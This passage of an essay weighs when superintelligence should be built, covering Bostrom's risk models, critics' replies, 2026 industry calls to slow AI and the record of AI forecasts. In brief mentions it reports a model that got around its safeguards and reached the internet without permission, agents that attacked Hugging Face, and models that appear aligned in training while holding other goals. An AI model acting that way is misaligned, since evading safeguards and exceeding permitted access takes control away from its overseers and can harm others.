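A horrifying trade is hard to rule out under the simple model. Suppose a machine gives 1,400 years of life to a random 3% of humanity and kills everyone else today. Before the selection, each person's remaining life expectancy is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. A launch with a 97% risk of killing everyone gives the same figure, and Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could equally stand for the expected share of people who die. Critics conclude that anyone who would refuse the trade should also refuse the launch. The launch may be worse, since the trade leaves about 250 million survivors who could have children.

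Bostrom has replied that the model shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable. He adds that killing a chosen group may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the trade gives people very unequal lives. He is right about the inequality, but the moral difference is smaller than he suggests, because switching on a machine that will probably kill everyone is more than letting technology advance. The problem also persists in his later models. In the example with a 50% starting risk, launching at the best moment still had a 32% chance of killing everyone.

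In the models, death is also the worst possible result. A tyrant with obedient machines, or an AI that was almost friendly, might keep people alive in misery for centuries. Any serious chance of that would reduce how much risk is worth taking.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that ordinary people share the preferences in the model. He expects that most would find it absurd to be asked what risk of extinction they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and wouldn't name even 1%.

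The comparison with surgery supports Häggström. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, however good the odds, and a launch would be like operating on 8 billion patients at once. Waiting would also be imposed on people who haven't agreed to it, including dying people who would gladly take the risk. But they would die of illnesses that nobody gave them, while a failed launch would kill healthy people who had refused.

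Häggström is also infuriated that Bostrom can disown a reckless conclusion by saying he was only exploring one view. Bostrom has said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and that he wanted to examine one part of ethics at a time. This is a normal way for a philosopher to work, but a politician who remembers only the surgery comparison will miss that the conclusion depends on the person-affecting view.

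### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted future people too. Other galaxies could support so many people that each second's delay in settling them loses trillions of possible lives. Even so, he argued that a utilitarian should put safety first. If civilization could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of the future. Extinction would lose all of it, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 10 million years.

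On this view, a civilization facing the 50% risk that falls by 5% a year should wait more than 300 years before launch if nothing else could destroy it. If other dangers had a one-in-1,000 chance of wiping it out each year, the best wait would be about 64 years. Almost everyone now alive would die during the first wait, and most would die during the second.

Most people care about their descendants, but they wouldn't let everyone they know die to make a distant civilization slightly safer. Even a modest concern for the future justifies a much longer wait. If people would give up a tenth of their own expected years for later generations, they could wait nearly 22 years instead of 8.8 in the 50% example, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to about 16%.

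A medical breakthrough would ease the conflict. Bostrom considers a treatment that, within five years, cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90%. People could then wait 50 years for superintelligence with about the same risk of dying as they now face over ten years. He thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if superintelligence is still decades away. But if AI well short of superintelligence could produce it, that would be a good reason to build the medical tools first.

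### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky at first wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible, then spent years trying to work out how to build a friendly AI. By 2023 he was calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to training large AI systems.

He explained much of his pessimism in a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin*. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first failure with a superintelligence might kill everyone, so they would have to get the hardest part right on the first try. They would also have to rely on methods they had tested only on weaker systems, which can't do the things that make a superintelligence dangerous.

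Because developers now train AI instead of writing its goals, a model can also behave well in training without having the goals they intended. Yudkowsky compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favored humans who had more descendants, but humans still invented contraception.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty that would ban advanced AI and research into better algorithms. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Bostrom notes that they still seem to want humanity to build superintelligence, but after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

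Yudkowsky once expected a friendly AI to raise human intelligence. He still hopes for both, but he now wants to raise human intelligence first, so that more intelligent people can work out how to make AI friendly.

Amplification is a bet that cleverer researchers would greatly increase Bostrom's r, the rate at which research reduces the risk each year. Suppose launching today would carry a 99% risk, and present-day researchers reduce the remaining risk by only 1% a year. The best wait is about 35 years, and launching then would still carry a 69% risk. Suppose instead that amplified researchers start work after 25 years and reduce the remaining risk by 20% a year. After ten more years it would be about 8%. Even counting only people alive today, and using Bostrom's death rate, their expected remaining years of life would rise from about 200 to 560.

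If the risk today were only 10%, the same 35-year wait would cut their expected years of life from 1,260 to about 600. Much of the disagreement about which route should come first is therefore about how dangerous AI already is and how quickly ordinary researchers can make it safer.

### Would cleverer people make us safer?

Benson-Tilsen gives the fullest defence of this order in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He begins with a reversal test. He argues that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger. He says this isn't really a proof, and its first step is doubtful, because people who weren't clever enough to build AI would have nothing to fear from it.

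One of his better arguments is that safety needs more ideas than destruction does, just as surgery takes more knowledge than cutting someone open. Another is that if the first serious mistake with AI is fatal, researchers can't learn how to make AI safe by trial and error, so they will have to rely unusually heavily on thinking ahead. For both reasons, extra intelligence should help people who want a safe machine more than people who merely want a powerful one.

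Cleverer people might also have less reason to build superintelligence. If millions of human geniuses were already curing cancer and slowing ageing, the promised benefits of AI would look less urgent. Benson-Tilsen thinks more intelligent leaders of AI companies would see the danger more clearly, since most of them don't want to die either. And if nearly everyone much cleverer than these leaders told them to stop, the leaders would find it harder to dismiss the warning as ignorance.

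The main argument against Benson-Tilsen is that many of the new geniuses would go to work for AI companies and speed up the dangerous research. He accepts that this could happen, but replies that a society which directs its cleverest people to dangerous work has a deeper problem, and that solving it will take intelligence too. This is true, but the geniuses might build dangerous AI before they solved that problem. Very able people already lead the AI companies, and many of them knew the arguments about extinction before they started. Money, rivalry and the belief that someone worse would otherwise build it first can influence clever people as much as anyone.

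He also says his case depends on wide access to amplification. If nearly everyone had it, the majority who don't want superintelligence would become better at restraining the minority who do. With limited access, that minority might get amplification first.

Time is a more serious obstacle. A child selected as an embryo today will need 20 to 25 years to become a researcher, so she could start work around 2050. At the present rate, about 1.5 billion people will die over the next 25 years. Today's selection methods also can't produce the geniuses Benson-Tilsen wants, and methods that would work on adults are even less developed.

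A halt to AI would therefore probably have to last a generation, while chips became cheaper and researchers who disagreed with the halt had a strong incentive to cheat. Amplification would be a sensible way to use that time if governments could enforce the halt, but otherwise superintelligence would arrive while the first amplified children were still at school.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

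The AI companies themselves supported a far shorter delay. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He was still hopeful about medicine, and he knew the harm delay could do, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, two developments had persuaded him: AI was starting to help build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought slowing down to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed first placing outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement that included authoritarian countries.

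In 2023, Amodei saw less point in slowing down. According to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026), he explained that models were then too limited for researchers to study deception or loss of control properly. His reasoning is close to Bostrom's argument for pausing late, although Amodei wants to slow down before anyone has a superintelligence to test.

His delay is easy to justify even if only people now alive count. With a 20% risk, a two-year delay is worthwhile at Bostrom's death rate if it lowers the risk to 16%. At the real death rate, lowering it to 19% would be enough. It is harder to get everyone to slow down and to use the time well.

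*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Governments were less keen. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) describes how President Trump refused and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei had made the Chinese reaction more likely by also asking for tighter limits on China's access to chips. Those limits might give American companies room to slow down, but they give China little reason to trust an invitation to do the same.

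Later in September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called this a precaution, not a response to an incident. The delay will last at least six weeks, but smaller research projects are continuing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security,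 and more than 100 other employees are following them.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei suggests that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. These waits directly lengthen what Ord calls the generation time. If each cycle took three months, a 14-day wait would make it about 16% longer, and a 90-day wait would double it. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue the research.

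On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improve. UA.News reports that OpenAI wants to track intelligence partly by how well a model predicts text, though OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate this differently. OpenAI hasn't explained what would happen to a company that broke the limit. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. Competitors that agree to slow down together may break laws against cartels, so they may need governments to act first.

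In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a good objection to the now-or-never model, but not to Bostrom's later models, in which safety work reduces the risk. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. He also thinks that Anthropic, by racing to set a good example, encourages everyone else to race.

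Six weeks is a short delay by any of these calculations. About 0.09% of people would die in that time, so even if every future cure came six weeks later, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it will. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress on security by January.

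## How have the optimists' forecasts fared?

A six-week delay matters more if superintelligence is a year away than if it is forty years away. Optimists have been predicting when it will arrive since the 1960s, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to show which kinds of forecast they tend to get right.

### Dates that have come due

I. J. Good's forecast was the first to fail. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

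In 1993 Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge committed to a range, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a singularity, but the range has four years left.

Vinge also described what we might see if he was wrong. At a 1992 workshop, a minority of researchers suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people assumed, which would have made the computers of the time up to ten billion times too weak to match a brain. If so, Vinge expected hardware progress to start levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers wouldn't be able to automate the design of better chips. Processor clock speeds did level off around 2005, but manufacturers put more processors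 on each chip, so total computing power kept growing. Today's AI runs on chips of that kind.

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil made the forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on it. Under their rules, three judges interview the machine and three humans, and each judge spends two hours with each candidate.

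In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a Turing test with five-minute conversations. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona. Kurzweil's bet requires two hours with a suspicious judge, which is much harder, but it would no longer be surprising if he won.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the organizers of a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research asked attendees when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never".

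Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is harder to score even in principle, because there is no agreed way to measure what he predicted. In 2005 he defined the singularity as the time when the machine intelligence created each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing.

### Who grades Kurzweil?

In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. He counted the first two groups as correct and gave himself a score of 86%.

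The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers from the online forum LessWrong to grade the predictions for 2009, and they judged about half right and half wrong. Armstrong thought this was a pretty good result for predictions made ten years ahead. In 2020 he had 34 volunteers grade 105 predictions for 2019 from the same book, and they judged more than half flatly false.

Part of the difference is that Kurzweil was lenient about lateness. He called predictions "essentially correct" if he thought they were running only a year or two behind. Even without them, his score is 78%.

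Disagreement about what counts as coming true probably matters more. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most of their text by dictation. Dictation software worked in 2009, but most people still typed. Suppose that of 100 predictions, 50 clearly came true, 14 clearly failed and 36 were about products that existed but few people used. Judging only whether the technology existed gives a score of 86%, while judging whether it became common gives 50%. Kurzweil often wrote that things would be common, so the volunteers' stricter standard seems fairer, and their reputations didn't depend on the result.

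### Machines on time, bodies late

The failures aren't spread evenly. Kurzweil has done best on computers. In 1990, for example, he predicted that a machine would beat the world chess champion before the end of the century, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. He has done much worse on medicine and the human body:

| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | 1965 | 2000 | Failed |
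| Greater-than-human intelligence (Vinge) | 1993 | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Machine passes the Turing test (Kurzweil) | 1999 | 2029 | Open, and looks achievable |
| Implants that improve memory and reasoning become available (Kurzweil) | 1999 | 2029 | Open, but none is close to sale |
| Medical robots the size of blood cells (Kurzweil) | 2005 | 2020s | Open, but none is in use |
| Medicine adds over a year of life expectancy every year (Kurzweil) | late 2000s | early 2020s | Failed |
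| Singularity (Kurzweil) | 2005 | 2045 | Open |

Kurzweil's forecast of how fast life expectancy would rise was too high by more than a factor of ten. American life expectancy at birth rose from about 77.5 years in 2005 to 79 in 2024, or roughly one month per year. He now expects medicine to reach the pace he forecast in the early 2030s, and he has also moved his forecast for robots that would link our brains to computers into the 2030s.

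Vinge made a related mistake when he said intelligence amplification would be much easier than AI. He thought an implant carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. More than thirty years later, fast users of a brain implant move a cursor at about 10 bits per second. Meanwhile, engineers have built AI systems that write mathematical proofs. Altman predicted in 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems that could produce new insights, and in mathematics he seems to have been right.

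Kurzweil can reply that medicine will speed up once AI does the research. That may well happen, but this is another forecast, and his record gives it little support. A sensible reader would take his dates for machines fairly seriously and add a decade or more to his dates for changes to the human body. People who hoped to enhance themselves in time to keep up with the machines have the most reason to be disappointed.

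### Just in time for the forecaster?

In the early 1990s the computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that several male colleagues expected mind uploading to become possible around the time they turned seventy. The writer Kevin Kelly later turned this into the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people date their hopeful predictions just within their own lifetimes.

The famous cases fit the law rather well. Good would have been 84 at his deadline, and Vinge would have been 86 at the end of his range, though he died in 2024. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. But critics tend to remember the cases that fit, so the law needs testing on forecasters in general.

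Armstrong and his colleague Kaj Sotala tested the law in 2012 on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. If it were true, the predicted dates should have clustered just before each forecaster's expected death, but they didn't. Instead, more than a third of the forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Müller and Bostrom also complain that predictions cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when they are made. Wishing to escape death doesn't explain this pattern. A date 20 years away is soon enough to excite people, and few will remember the prediction when the date arrives.

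The surveys look a little like a forecast that always stays 25 years away, and so doesn't respond to evidence. When Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, about 27 years later. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. The date for a 50% chance was 2047, 24 years away, so the forecast wait had shortened by only about three years in a decade.

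The comparison is a bit unfair, because Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical human, while the later AI Impacts survey set a higher standard. Its date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a nearly identical survey in 2022. Researchers who were repeating "25 years" out of habit wouldn't have changed their estimates so much in one year.

The experts were no better at predicting how AI would arrive. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most, 48% chose cognitive science, more than any other approach. Only 40% chose artificial neural networks and 36% large datasets, although today's models depend on both. Whole brain emulation was chosen by 46% of the respondents who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, but by none of the most-cited AI researchers surveyed.

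### When do people expect it now?

Forecasts of human-level AI range from next year to the next century, partly because forecasters define it differently. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts when AI will be able to replace human AI researchers. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, at least about 1,800 people have answered each of the two main questions on general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. It published their latest predicted dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

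| Forecaster | What must exist | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human team working without AI | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system that passes a Turing test, does well on two written tests and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI: one system that passes a longer, harder Turing test and can also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
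| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI that beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Machines that could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. Yet respondents put the automation of all occupations 69 years after that of all tasks. Many of them can't have had a settled view, so none of these dates is reliable to the nearest year, or perhaps even the nearest decade.

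The institute's figures also need careful reading. Its dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree by then that it has, which is a prediction about other people's opinions. A commenter under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, says the institute corrected an earlier report that had not clearly separated predictions about opinions from predictions about events. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance.

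The AI Futures forecasters often revise their views in public. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automating software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that a new model had impressed him, so he now thought an AI would need to manage tasks that take a human one year, rather than three. This change was a judgement, and it shows how much a single assumption can shift the date.

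In August Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance that AI could replace human AI researchers before 2029. By November all the group's forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They had just read METR's guess that AI had caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

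The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees about the direction but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at a little under 50%, but if nobody slows down, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks the fast forecasts rely on tests that are tidier than real work, because test designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He points to OpenAI's own data on research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Between June and October, the length of those tasks grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. This is a good reason to distrust extrapolation from tests. But the data cover only a few months, and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company that METR studied, so the two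 companies may be progressing at different speeds.

### Do people expect it to go well?

In the 2023 survey reported by Grace and colleagues, 68% of AI researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Among all respondents, between 38% and 51% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded.

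The balance looked similar a decade earlier. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence:

| Average probability | Everyone | AGI conference-goers | Most-cited AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 28% | 20% |
| On balance good | 28% | 25% | 40% |
| More or less neutral | 17% | 12% | 19% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 12% | 13% |
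| Extremely bad | 18% | 24% | 8% |

The people most committed to building general AI expected extreme results, both good and bad, while the most-cited researchers expected milder, mostly good ones. Only 31% of those invited replied, and two of the four groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped organize, so the overall averages may not represent the field.

The American public is more pessimistic. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults, and 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, while 42% expected a negative one. In September Politico polled more than 2,000 adults, and about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Of all respondents, 17% were almost certain that it could, and 22% saw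 a very small risk or none.

"Moderate" has no number attached, so some of these people may be no more worried than a researcher who says 5%. Answers about what should be done are easier to interpret. In the same poll, 48% thought AI was advanced enough that developers should pause, including 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) takes its title from the result of another national poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% want independent safety standards for AI companies.

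Many of the same people like what AI might do for science. In *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a University of Wisconsin survey, 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% thought it would make life worse. About 66% thought it would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and 59% thought it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also describes Americans as optimistic about scientific advances but wanting to slow AI down, not stop it. These answers suggest that many people believe optimists about what AI could achieve but doubt that it will turn out well.

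### Is it a religion, or a sales pitch?

Some critics think the hope itself needs explaining. The religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that writers such as Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had borrowed the story of Jewish and Christian apocalypse. In both, the present world is flawed and the body decays, but a new world is coming soon in which the faithful will live for ever in better bodies. He added that these promises bring robotics prestige and money.

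In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping movements that they call TESCREAL, including transhumanism, singularitarianism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements inherited the aims of twentieth-century eugenics, and that the promise of utopia lets companies excuse the harm they do now. The astrophysicist Adam Becker, in *More Everything Forever* (2025), describes an ideology of salvation through technology that gives billionaires a noble reason to keep growing their businesses.

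In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) thinks even warnings about superintelligence serve the people who issue them. A company that says it is building something godlike and dangerous makes itself look indispensable. He argues that governments then focus on imaginary catastrophes and overlook warehouse workers whose every movement is already controlled by an algorithm.

This criticism has considerable merit. The people promising cures and abundance often own shares in the companies that would supply them, and Kurzweil advises the nanoparticle company Subsense. O'Sullivan's claim that the story helps companies argue for minimal regulation is less convincing after the autumn of 2026, when Amodei asked for laws that would slow his own company down. A cynic could answer that such laws would also slow its rivals. Most Americans don't seem to share that suspicion, since only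 26% told Politico that AI leaders issued their warnings as a marketing stunt.

A person's motives can make her testimony nearly worthless as evidence without making it false. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that superintelligence is near. A chief executive who needs investors would say it was near with 90% probability if it were and 80% if it weren't, so hearing him should raise your estimate only to 53%. An independent tester who would say it was near with 90% probability if it were and 20% if it weren't should raise your estimate to 82%. The critics give us good reason to ignore the chief executive but not the tester. They also give us no reason to ignore arguments that anyone can check, such as Good's, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who profits from it.

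The comparison with religion can also be tested to some extent. Movements that expect the end of the world usually respond to a failed date by choosing a later one. Kurzweil's forecast of blood-cell robots fits this pattern. The AI Futures forecasters, by contrast, have moved their dates in both directions and published a calculation showing that events were progressing more slowly than their scenario predicted. They may still be badly wrong about 2027, but we will find out within thirteen months.
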